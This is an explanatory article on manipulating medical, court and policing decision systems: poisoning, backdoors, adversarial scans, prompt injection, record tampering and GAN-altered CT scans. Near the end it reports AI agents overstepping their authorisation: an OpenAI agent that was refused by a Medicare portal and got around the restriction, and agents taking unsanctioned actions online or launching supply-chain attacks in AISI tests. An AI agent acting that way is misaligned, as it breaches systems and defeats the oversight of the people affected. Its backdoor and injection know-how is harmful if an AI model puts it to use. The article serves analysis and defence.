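# Manipulation and weaponisation of automated decision systems in medicine, courts and policing

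## What are these systems, and what counts as attacking one?

An automated decision system is software whose output makes or shapes a decision about a person, such as a patient, defendant or suspect. The output might be a diagnosis, a bail recommendation or a suspect match. In *New Technology, Old Injustice*, a study of European police and prisons for the civil liberties group Statewatch, Ferris and Lyall (2025) use the British government's definition of automated decision-making, which covers both software that decides alone and software that only assists a human. They also point out that most of the systems in European policing and criminal justice use classic statistics rather than artificial intelligence. An attacker can tamper with a simple points table as well as a neural network, and either can keep someone in jail.

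### Three typical systems

The typical system in a hospital is an image classifier, a model trained on scans with known diagnoses. For a new scan, it outputs a probability that the image contains, say, a tumour or a bleed. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of those authorised in the last three years. They warn that authorisation does not show whether hospitals use a device. The best source on adoption is a 2025 survey of American hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 of them and found that 81% used AI of some kind, 55% used it to help interpret images and 54% used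 it for clinical decision support.

Language models, which produce text, have spread faster. In the same survey, 73% of hospitals had software that turns a recording of the consultation into a clinical note. Individual doctors report much less use in diagnosis. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports that 81% of the nearly 1,700 physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association used AI at work, but only 17% used it for assistive diagnosis. The two surveys are compatible because a hospital counts as a user even if only one department has the tool.

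Courts use risk scores, numbers that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. A common one in the United States is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the funder Arnold Ventures built from about 750,000 past cases. It uses a defendant's characteristics and criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear and one for new criminal activity, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts had the PSA by December 2025. An undated count in *Where are PRAI being used* (PRAI are pretrial risk assessment instruments) lists the PSA and a few similar national tools in 11 entire states and 178 counties elsewhere. Risk scores are also used beyond bail, in prison, parole and probation, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's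 *Risk Assessment Landscape*.

England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which combines an officer's questionnaire with statistical predictors. Staff completed 476,474 assessments in the year to 12 January 2025, according to *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (Ministry of Justice, 2025). The ministry planned to roll out a replacement nationally in 2026. McClory Tiarks et al. (2026) describe proposals to bring AI into risk assessment and sentence planning in the probation service.

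The typical system in policing is the face search. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, and the software compares it with a gallery of known faces and returns the closest matches. Britain has had a national face search tool since 2014, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports more than 250,000 searches in 2024 and says an inspectorate advised forces to search every available image before closing an investigation. The rate has since passed 25,000 a month, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. New York's police search arrest and parole photographs, and the NYPD's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), pairs the software with human analysis and further investigation.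 Some American forces also pay for Clearview AI, a private service. In 2024 the company claimed 50 billion stored images and 2 million police searches in a year, according to The Record's *Law enforcement searches of Clearview AI facial recognition doubled in past year*, which relies on the company's word for both figures.

### From stored data to a decision

Suppose that police in New Mexico arrest a man on a felony charge, and a judge must decide whether to release him before trial.

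A defendant's history is stored in databases that police, jails and courts maintain. Anyone who can edit those databases can change the defendant's score without access to the model, which is record tampering. The records may already be unreliable, which would make another false entry hard to notice. Severson and colleagues had 53,268 potential cases for their study but kept only 10,872, from two of six districts, largely because they could not rely on the jail booking and release data from the other four.

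Next, someone enters the relevant facts into the tool. For the PSA, these are mostly matters of record. OASys inputs are easier to skew because a prison or probation officer also scores things like accommodation, drug misuse, "temper control" and attitudes, and both the officer and the person being assessed can influence those scores.

An attacker could also tamper with the model itself by corrupting the past cases it learns from (data poisoning), changing its weights, or planting a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present (a backdoor). Tampering is easier to notice in a short points formula than in a neural network, because a clerk can recompute the formula by hand.

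The scores then go to the courtroom, where a release matrix, a table that varies by district, converts them into recommended conditions. Altering a defendant's scores in transit would affect only that defendant, while editing an entry in the matrix would affect every defendant with the corresponding scores, even though the scores themselves would still be correct.

The judge makes the final decision. Severson and colleagues recommend using the PSA as one component of a decision that leaves room for judicial discretion. An attacker would want the judge to use less discretion, and would count on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence.

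The judge's decision also goes back into the records, which can hide an attack. If the judge detains the man, he never gets the chance to prove the score wrong by turning up for his hearing. Validation studies cannot catch the mistake either. The New Mexico researchers had to exclude defendants who stayed in custody throughout, because they had no behaviour on release to measure. A forged score may therefore show up in later statistics if it frees a dangerous man, but not if it jails a harmless one.

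A scan follows much the same path, from scanner to image archive to classifier to the doctor's screen. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals with AI for image interpretation got it solely from sources other than the supplier of their electronic records. The image therefore commonly passes between separate products, and an attacker could interfere at any connection. Notes drafted by a language model also feed back into the system, because they become part of the record that the next doctor or model reads.

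A face search compares a probe image with a gallery of stored pictures, and an attacker can target either. British police take probe images from CCTV, mobile phones and social media, and a stranger may have edited a picture before the police obtained it. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, Britain's National Physical Laboratory found that the software UK police use returns the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. If the culprit is missing from the gallery, because he has never been in custody or somebody has deleted his photograph, the software will return either nothing or an innocent lookalike.

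### Corrupting, gaming and weaponising

Corrupting a system means altering its stored data, its model or its output so that the result is false. In an invented example, a burglar's cousin gets hold of a court clerk's password and deletes two missed hearings from the burglar's file. The model, working as its makers intended, then lowers the burglar's score for failing to appear from 5 to 2.

Gaming means supplying inputs chosen to obtain a wanted output, without breaking into the system. For example, a patient might learn which answers on a hospital's intake questionnaire trigger an urgent scan, and give those answers. Gaming need not involve a lie. In Statewatch's *UK*, a news report on OASys, former prisoner Sobanan Narenthiran says fellow inmates warned him about talking too freely, because prisoners who were candid about their "risk factors" could lose privileges and chances of parole.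 A prisoner who takes that advice is gaming the assessment, even if most people would consider it prudent.

Weaponisation is the use of a system, whether hacked or working as built, to harm a chosen person or group. For example, a police chief who wants to silence a journalist could, without changing any records or code, have her photograph compared with the footage from every unsolved theft in the city until someone in it resembles her.

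The categories overlap. Someone who inserts a false conviction into a rival's file both corrupts the system and weaponises it. For a doctored photograph, the category depends on where the change is made. A man who retouches his own photograph before submitting it is gaming the system, while a hacker who retouches it inside the archive is corrupting the system.

All three require intent, but most wrong outputs are unintentional. In the New Mexico data, 48.5% of the defendants with the worst score for failing to appear did come to court. A tool that estimates probabilities will misjudge many individuals even when nobody is at fault. Clerical mistakes are also more common than deliberate manipulation. People in prison told Statewatch about OASys reports that listed the wrong offence or included facts about a co-defendant.

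Bias is different again because it skews results in a particular direction, even when nobody intended it. An official evaluation of OASys, quoted by Statewatch, found that its predictions were less accurate for Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity offenders than for white ones. Ferris and Lyall trace such results to historical police data, which carry the effects of past policing into present scores. They would probably resist a sharp distinction between bias and attack, since people suffer either way, and they want the systems prohibited. The distinction still matters for detection, because bias affects whole groups and appears in averages if the relevant data have been kept, while an attack on one person barely changes those averages. New Mexico's researchers could not test for racial bias because race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of their sample. Bias becomes weaponisation when an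 official learns that a tool wrongly disadvantages a minority and deploys it for that reason.

### Who would attack, and with what access

| Possible attacker | What they want | What access they have |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | Harm to an exile or an official; public distrust of hospitals and courts | Remote intrusion, directly or through a supplier |
| The person's own government | Control of opponents or of an unwelcome group | Lawful command of databases, thresholds and watchlists |
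| Criminals | Ransom; a clean record or a missed match for one of their own | Intrusion, stolen passwords, bribed staff |
| Insiders | Money, favours, revenge, an easier workload | A valid login and the right to make entries or run searches |
| Vendors | Sales, renewals, silence about defects | The model, its training data and its updates |
| Litigants and defendants | A lower score or a better ruling | Their own answers, documents and filings |
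| Patients | A treatment, a prescription or an insurance payment | Their own account of symptoms and the papers they bring |

Technical skill matters less in attacking these systems than one might expect. Foreign states and criminals usually have to break in or recruit someone, but all other attackers already have a legitimate way to interact with the system. A defence that only keeps intruders out will not stop them.

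Insiders have evidently needed only a login to look people up on such systems. The IAPP's *BuzzFeed News investigation reveals law enforcement use of Clearview AI* (2021), a summary from an association of privacy professionals, reports that more than 7,000 people at 1,803 American public agencies had run searches on the service. Some had looked up protesters, or their own friends and relatives, and their superiors often did not know that staff were using the tool. The figures are five years old and do not prove that anybody came to harm.

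Governments can also widen a system's reach simply by deciding to. British police began to run face searches against the passport database, although most people in it had done nothing suspicious. Across 31 forces, these searches rose from 2 in 2020 to 417 in 2023, according to Privacy International's *Revealed*. Police search custody photographs far more often, and looking for a suspect is not persecution, but a government that wanted to find its critics could use the same tool.

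One vendor can supply many agencies, so a fault or hidden behaviour in its product could reach every agency that installs it. Ferris and Lyall report that three of Germany's 16 federal states use systems from the American company Palantir. Outsiders would struggle to find such a problem. Amnesty International's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Systems* notes that freedom of information laws commonly exempt commercial secrets, and that public-private projects blur who is responsible for reducing risks.

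### Why these fields attract attack

People have a lot at stake in the output of these systems. If a system misses a tumour, the patient can lose the months in which treatment would have worked. Fair Trials' *Automating Injustice* lists what police and court predictions can influence, including stop and search, fines, arrest, sentencing and probation. It also lists consequences outside criminal law, such as losing welfare payments or even one's children. Someone who would once have had to bribe a judge or frighten a witness may now be able to change the outcome by altering a number.

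The person affected often cannot see the score. A patient with a clean report has no particular reason to ask whether software read the scan first. Defendants may know that a score exists but be unable to examine it, because the model is too complex to follow or its maker claims it is proprietary. Amnesty International argues that this undermines equality of arms, the principle that neither side in a trial should be at a serious disadvantage. Even the use of a face search can stay hidden. In July 2026, Biometric Update reported that a judge had ordered the disclosure of Clearview AI's role in an arrest in Washington, DC.

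Some of this secrecy is deliberate, and the argument for it is reasonable. When Statewatch asked for the OASys manual, the Ministry of Justice refused, arguing that people who knew the exact criteria might tailor their answers to get lower scores, which would leave real risks unrecognised and the public less safe. But withholding the manual also makes it harder for a prisoner to spot when an officer, who has a copy, has scored him wrongly, whether by accident or on purpose.

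## What kinds of attack are there, and how do they work?

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The system can be predictive, such as a scan classifier or a risk score, or generative, such as a language model that drafts clinical notes. An attacker who tries to make the system produce the answer he wants, such as a different diagnosis or bail decision, is attempting what NIST calls an integrity violation. His knowledge can range from white-box, where he has the whole model, to black-box, where he can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

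NIST's guide covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. It leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity, so it has no separate entry for record tampering. A court that checked its risk tool only against NIST's list would overlook record tampering.

| Attack | NIST's name | When it happens | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Availability or targeted poisoning | Training | Some of the training examples |
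| Backdoor | Backdoor or model poisoning | Training, then use | Training data, training code or the model, plus a later input |
| Adversarial example | Evasion | Use | The input |
| Prompt injection | Direct or indirect prompt injection | Use | The user's own prompt, or a document that the model reads |
| Record tampering | None | Use | An entry in a database |

### Data poisoning

A predictive model learns from past cases, each with a label, such as the diagnosis for a scan or whether a defendant came to court. The simplest way to poison the data is to flip labels, for instance by labelling healthy scans as cancerous. If the attacker flips enough of them, the model gets worse for everybody, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the usual accuracy measures will normally reveal the decline.

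Targeted poisoning is harder to spot because it changes the model's answer for only a few chosen cases. An attacker can also target everyone who shares some feature. This takes little knowledge of the model, and the number of false examples needed is proportional to the size of the group, so small minorities are easier to target. For example, someone who wanted a risk-scoring tool to rate people from one small town harshly could mark a few dozen former defendants from that town as having missed their hearings. The tool would then predict that people from there tend to miss hearings, while its average accuracy across the state would hardly change.

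An attacker can sometimes poison training data without access to the labels or the developer's computers. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies subtly altered examples, which honest experts then label correctly. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an address that has lapsed and replace the content there.

The real cases that NIST lists come from outside medicine and criminal justice. They include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's spam filter and a malware detection service, all of which kept learning from material the public sent them. A risk score fitted once to old court records gives an attacker far less opportunity, because he has to tamper with the records before the score is built.

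If the developer keeps the training set, the poisoned examples remain in it as evidence. Investigators can then trace a wrong answer back to the examples that caused it, but someone has to notice the wrong answer first.

### Backdoors

BadNets (2017), the first published backdoor attack of this kind, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The model learned to put any image with the patch into that class. Later attacks have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.

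An attacker who plants a backdoor through the training data must later also put the trigger into an input. A vendor can plant a backdoor without touching the data, because it controls the training code and the finished model. Ordinary testing will not reveal the backdoor, since the test images do not contain the trigger. Some tools search a model for triggers, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, they generally assume a fixed pattern and struggle with subtler triggers.

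Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold, there are settings in which no practical tool would let a buyer detect a backdoor in a model.

The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two models. Honest training produces a classifier *h*, which answers +1 or −1. A dishonest trainer produces a classifier *g* and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can quickly turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* that gets the opposite answer, so *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *g* from *h*. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes searches that would take longer than the age of the universe. In the black-box version of the definition,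 the buyer can only query the model, while in the white-box version the buyer also has all its weights.

The first theorem applies to any training procedure and to a black-box buyer, who can run the classifier but not inspect it. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. The trainer adds a routine that checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature on the rest and, if it is, overrides the classifier's answer. In a scan, the signature could sit in the least significant digits of the pixel values. A buyer could run tests for years without hitting a valid signature by chance, and even someone who has seen several triggered scans cannot make a new one. However, the routine is not hidden,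 so a buyer who reads the code might spot it.

The white-box theorem is stronger because the backdoor should stay hidden even from a buyer who can inspect every weight, but it covers only models that use random Fourier features. In this method, the first layer of the network consists of random numbers and only the second layer learns. The trainer uses the right data and follows the right procedure, but draws the random numbers from a doctored source. Telling these numbers from properly drawn ones would mean solving lattice problems, which concern finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids and which cryptographers believe to be infeasible. But the backdoor is easy to copy. The trainer triggers it by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who obtains an original input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to get the key.

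A hospital that buys a scan classifier can't detect a backdoor by testing accuracy, because the backdoored model is about as accurate as one without the backdoor. Demanding the weights would help against a careless vendor, but not against one who had used the second construction. Some hospitals might retrain the model a little on their own patients' data, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that a vendor can prepare for this by converting any network into a slightly larger one that gives identical answers and doesn't change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method.

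The hospital could ask for cryptographic proof that the vendor trained the model as agreed. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and this approach suits a vendor who only rents out computing power better than one whose expertise the hospital is paying for. The hospital could also add random noise to each scan before the model processes it, a technique related to certified robustness. This neutralises a backdoor only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers it, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

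A court that uses a short points table is safer, because the table has too few possible inputs to contain a signature that nobody could guess. The theorems matter more for courts that buy a system complex enough to need a neural network.

The results also have limits when applied to hospitals. The white-box proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than modern image classifiers, and the paper leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive the long training of deep networks. The paper proves that a vendor could plant a backdoor but gives no example of a vendor doing so.

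A backdoor from an outsider who can only poison the data may be easier to deal with. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If the training procedure can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models, attack success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

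However, the defender needs examples of the trigger at work, which a hospital might get only after an attack. The proof also doesn't cover a vendor who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or the random numbers. A dishonest supplier is therefore a greater threat to buyers than an outsider who slips bad scans into the supplier's data.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The attack does not change the model. A linear model shows how a change too small to see can have a large effect.

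Such a model multiplies each pixel value *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant *b*, to get a score:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

It converts the score into a probability with the logistic function, *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5.

Suppose that an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε and wants to lower the score. He subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by ε|*w*ᵢ|, so the total shift is

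ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

A scan of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. If the classifier's average absolute weight is 0.01 and the attack changes each pixel by at most ε = 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range, it can shift the score by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0. A scan with a score of 0.5 has a tumour probability of 0.62. The attack lowers the score to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, so a classifier with a probability threshold of 0.5 no longer flags the scan.

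Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, because most of the changes would cancel out. If all the weights have the same absolute value, the typical shift from random noise is 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A hospital that tests its classifier on grainy scans therefore learns little about how well the classifier would work on scans altered by an attacker.

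This argument comes from Goodfellow and colleagues' *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) sets out the algebra. The 2014 paper suggested that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. Its attack, the fast gradient sign method, replaces the weights with the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to each pixel. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

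The attack has held up better than this explanation of it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether deep networks are linear between an image and its adversarial version, and found that they are less linear in that direction than in a random one. The calculation above is therefore exact for a linear model but only a rough guide to a deep one.

The attacker needs to alter the image before the model processes it, and he needs the model's weights to calculate the alteration. Without the weights, he can send the model trial images and watch how its outputs change, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques, according to Vassilev and colleagues. He can also train a substitute model and hope that an image that fools it will fool the original. A patient cannot ask a hospital to run a thousand trial scans through its model, but someone with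 a copy of the same commercial product could experiment at home.

Real attackers often use cruder methods. One team examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the gradient-based optimisation common in academic research, which is unnecessary when simple edits fool the detector.

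The altered image is the main evidence of the attack. Comparing it with the scanner's original will expose the change, if the original survives where the attacker could not reach it. Without the original, the defender has to detect the attack from the altered image alone, which researchers have shown is about as hard as building a classifier that resists the attack.

### Prompt injection

Language models have a different weakness, which is that they receive instructions and data as one stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker can be the person using the model (direct injection) or a third party who plants the text in a document (indirect injection), in which case the user is often the victim.

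Indirect injection requires little access. A model may read a letter that a patient brings from another clinic, or a brief that a litigant files. The attacker does not need a login or knowledge of which model the institution uses, although knowing the model would help them test their wording. Vassilev and colleagues describe experiments in which planted text made models summarise sources falsely, give an answer the attacker had chosen, or leave out certain sources. If a model searches a collection of documents before it answers, one planted document can be enough for the attack to work.

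The injection changes one output and leaves the model and the facts in the database unaltered. But if that output is a clinical note that misstates a patient's allergies, it can mislead later readers who never open the letter it was based on.

The injected text stays in the letter as evidence. Attackers can put it in a part of the file that does not show on the screen, or encode it so that a quick search misses it, but a careful examination of the whole file should still find it. In March 2025, NIST judged that no available defence gave full protection against injections, and it suggested that designers assume they are possible whenever a model reads untrusted material.

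### Record tampering

Record tampering is simpler. Many risk scores use logistic regression, which applies the same formula as the linear model above to facts about a person instead of pixels. Each fact raises or lowers the log-odds of the predicted outcome, which is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the outcome's probability.

Adding a false prior record to a defendant's file can change a recommendation from release to detention. For example, a tool might estimate a 0.44 probability that a defendant will miss court, in a county that recommends detention at 0.5 or above. His log-odds are ln(0.44/0.56) = −0.24. If the tool gives a prior record a weight of 0.6, the false record raises his log-odds to 0.36, which corresponds to a probability of 0.59 and puts him above the detention threshold.

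The same false entry would push anyone with a true probability between about 0.35 and 0.5 over the threshold. Deleting a genuine record would lower a defendant's probability from 0.59 to 0.44. The attacker makes only one change here, whereas attacking the scan classifier required 10,000 coordinated changes and knowledge of the sign of every weight. He needs to know only that a prior record counts against a defendant, which anybody would guess.

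What he does need is write access to the database, which many clerks and officers already have.

An audit of the model will find nothing wrong, because the model has correctly scored a false record. The database may log who made each edit, although an administrator might be able to alter the log too. A real conviction should also have a court file with a charge and a hearing date, so a missing file would reveal the forgery. The defendant knows that he was never convicted, but he can object only if someone shows him the entry.

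### Changing one's own features

Defendants and patients can also change their inputs themselves, and economists and computer scientists have a formal model for this kind of gaming. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between two players, the Jury and the Contestant. The Jury first announces a rule *f* for classifying people. The Contestant, whose true features are *x*, can then present different features *x′* at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*). If *f* is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one, and a favourable decision is worth 1 to him, he chooses *x′* to maximise

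*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*).

The Jury wants its decisions to match what people deserve based on their true features, and it must choose a rule knowing that people will respond to it.

Suppose a hospital gives an urgent scan to anyone with a symptom score of at least 6 out of 10. Each patient values the scan at 1, and exaggerating by one point carries a burden of 0.4 in effort or unease. Patients will then exaggerate by up to 2.5 points to get the scan, since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, so everyone with a true score of at least 3.5 gets it. If the hospital knows these values, it can raise the threshold to 8.5, so that only patients with a true score of at least 6 get the scan, as it originally intended.

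The correction works only if everybody exaggerates. A patient with a true score of 7 who answers honestly would have got a scan under the old rule but no longer does. The model also assumes that people know the rule and find it equally easy to exaggerate. The British government refuses to release the OASys manual to try to keep its rules secret. In court, defendants rarely find it equally easy, because only some have a good lawyer to coach them.

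Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for finding a nearly optimal rule when the cost of changing features is "separable", meaning roughly that it is the difference between a quantity that depends on the new features and one that depends on the old. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that they had already shown that finding the best rule is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. The paper adds that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, even finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve is intractable.

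Institutions can also deter lying through the risk of an audit, which *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies as the missing lever. In the hospital example, if staff checked one patient in ten and being caught carried a penalty equivalent to 5, any exaggeration would carry an added expected penalty of 0.5. Patients would then exaggerate by at most 1.25 points, and the hospital could set its threshold at 7.25, so fewer honest patients would lose out.

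### The cost of breaking in

Unlike an insider, an outsider who wants to alter a record or a model usually has to break into a network first. That used to take skilled people a lot of time, but AI has begun to provide both the skill and the labour.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step intrusion into a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human professional roughly 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By 13 May 2026, Mythos had reportedly reached 6 of 10, according to *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a summary by the security company Tech Jack Solutions.

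These were controlled simulations, so success in them does not establish that a model could break into a particular hospital. Still, a model that succeeds half the time is a serious tool for an attacker who can run it again. In September 2026 AISI also reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without being authorised to, and did so more often than the company's earlier models. These attacks reach a victim through its software suppliers, so hospitals and courts that depend on outside vendors are exposed to them.

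AI agents have also tried to break into real systems without being told to. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) quotes a technical paper by AISI, which ran 122 attempts at two of its cyber challenges in July 2026 and found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. The agents' safety filters were off. Their attempts to break into real organisations failed, and AISI knew of no harm.

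A month earlier, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent had succeeded in getting into restricted files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The date comes from Australia's prime minister, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and public spending. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the agent asked the portal for information, was refused, and found a way around the restriction.

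The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent read files and, as far as anyone has reported, changed none. The case is evidence that AI can get past an access restriction on a government health site, but not that it can rewrite a patient's file. That would require write access to a different, probably better protected system.

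The breach also shows how long an intrusion can go unnoticed. Australia's prime minister said that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, in a message to a general Services Australia inbox.

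## Can a diagnosis be falsified?

Researchers have falsified diagnoses in experiments by altering a scan, hiding instructions where a language model will read them, or corrupting a model's training data. Some of these attacks fool only the software, while others also fool the doctor who checks its output.

### The first attacks on medical images

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer vision system that could make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. That year, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues tested how easily someone could fool such software. They built three classifiers, modelled on well-known successes of the time, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. On unaltered images the classifiers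 were right 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% of the time, respectively.

The first attack applied the fast gradient sign method 20 times, trimming any change that grew too large. When the attacker had full access to the model, the attack reduced accuracy to zero on all three tasks, and the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%. When the team crafted the images on a substitute model, as an attacker without this access might, accuracy fell to 0.01% on the retinal photographs, 15.1% on the X-rays and 37.9% on the skin photographs.

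The substitute was the same type of network as the target, so a real outsider might do worse. But Finlayson and colleagues point out that developers build most medical classifiers from the same few standard networks, which makes the target's type easy to guess.

The team also designed a visible patch that works on any image, wherever it is placed. Even when designed without access to the target model, the patch cut accuracy to below 10% on all three tasks. Patches cut from genuine medical images left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%, so covering part of the image does not by itself explain the drop. A doctor would notice the patch, but Finlayson and colleagues imagine someone sticking it to a camera lens that feeds images straight to software.

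Most of their scenarios involve money, including billing fraud. A drug company could alter scans from a clinical trial so that its drug seems to shrink tumours, or an insurer could alter photographs of mildly diseased eyes to avoid paying for surgery. These cases were hypothetical and depend on institutions giving the software's answer a lot of authority.

A cheat could also just submit somebody else's scan. Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones. An adversarial example would pass this check because it is still an image of the right patient. It would be especially hard to detect in a borderline case, where specialists might disagree about the diagnosis anyway.

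Finlayson and colleagues saw no simple, general fix for the models in the short term, so they urged serious consideration of ways to protect the images themselves. For example, the imaging device could immediately store a hash (a short code computed from the file) that investigators could later use to check whether anyone had changed the image. They admitted that getting a whole healthcare system to adopt such measures would be immensely difficult.

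### Adding and removing tumours

An adversarial example leaves the tumour visible to a radiologist. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, changed what the radiologist sees as well.

Their software uses generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one neural network, the generator, produces images and a second classifies images as real or generated. Training them against each other improves both. A CT scan of the lungs can contain more than 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, which was far too many for the GANs of the time to process. The software therefore cuts out a small cube, 32 voxels along each side, and blanks out its centre. The generator fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue, and the software pastes the cube back into the scan.

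Mirsky and colleagues trained one version only on large nodules of the kind that suggest cancer, so it always filled the gap with another large nodule. They trained a second version only on tiny benign nodules, so it replaced a tumour with healthy-looking tissue. The training scans came from a free public collection, and each version took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card. The whole process is automatic, which matters because a radiologist may read a scan soon after the patient leaves the scanner.

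Three radiologists, with 2, 5 and 7 years of experience, then read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the study. The team had added cancer to 30 of the scans, removed it from another 30 and left 20 unaltered. On the unaltered scans, the radiologists missed one cancer in 30 readings and raised no false alarms. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy. They thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

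The team then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to look for fakes in 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its evaluation section gives slightly different success rates for the attack, with 99.2% for added tumours and 95.8% for removed ones before the warning, and 70% and 90% after it. The percentages from after the warning are imprecise because the second round included only five scans of each altered type.

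The warning seems to have helped more with added tumours, as one would expect, since a removed tumour leaves much less to find. One radiologist learned to recognise a pattern that revealed several of the fakes. Between them, the three radiologists identified only 2 of 30 removals, and they suspected a removal in 5 of 23 places where there had never been a tumour.

The attack also fooled a lung-screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017. Mirsky and colleagues write that the model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered, but their detailed results show that it found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours the team had tried to remove from the scans.

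A cruder method, in which the team's software pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, failed. One of the radiologists recognised all ten as fakes, but also rejected three genuine scans. The pasted tumours cut through airways and did not match the noise in the surrounding image.

An attacker has to reach the scan before the radiologist does. With a hospital's permission, the team entered its radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the CT scanner and the network. The computer intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the hospital's system had sent unencrypted. The supplier of the image archive, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its customers did not normally encrypt this traffic. The test covered a single hospital several years ago, and others may have had better security even then.

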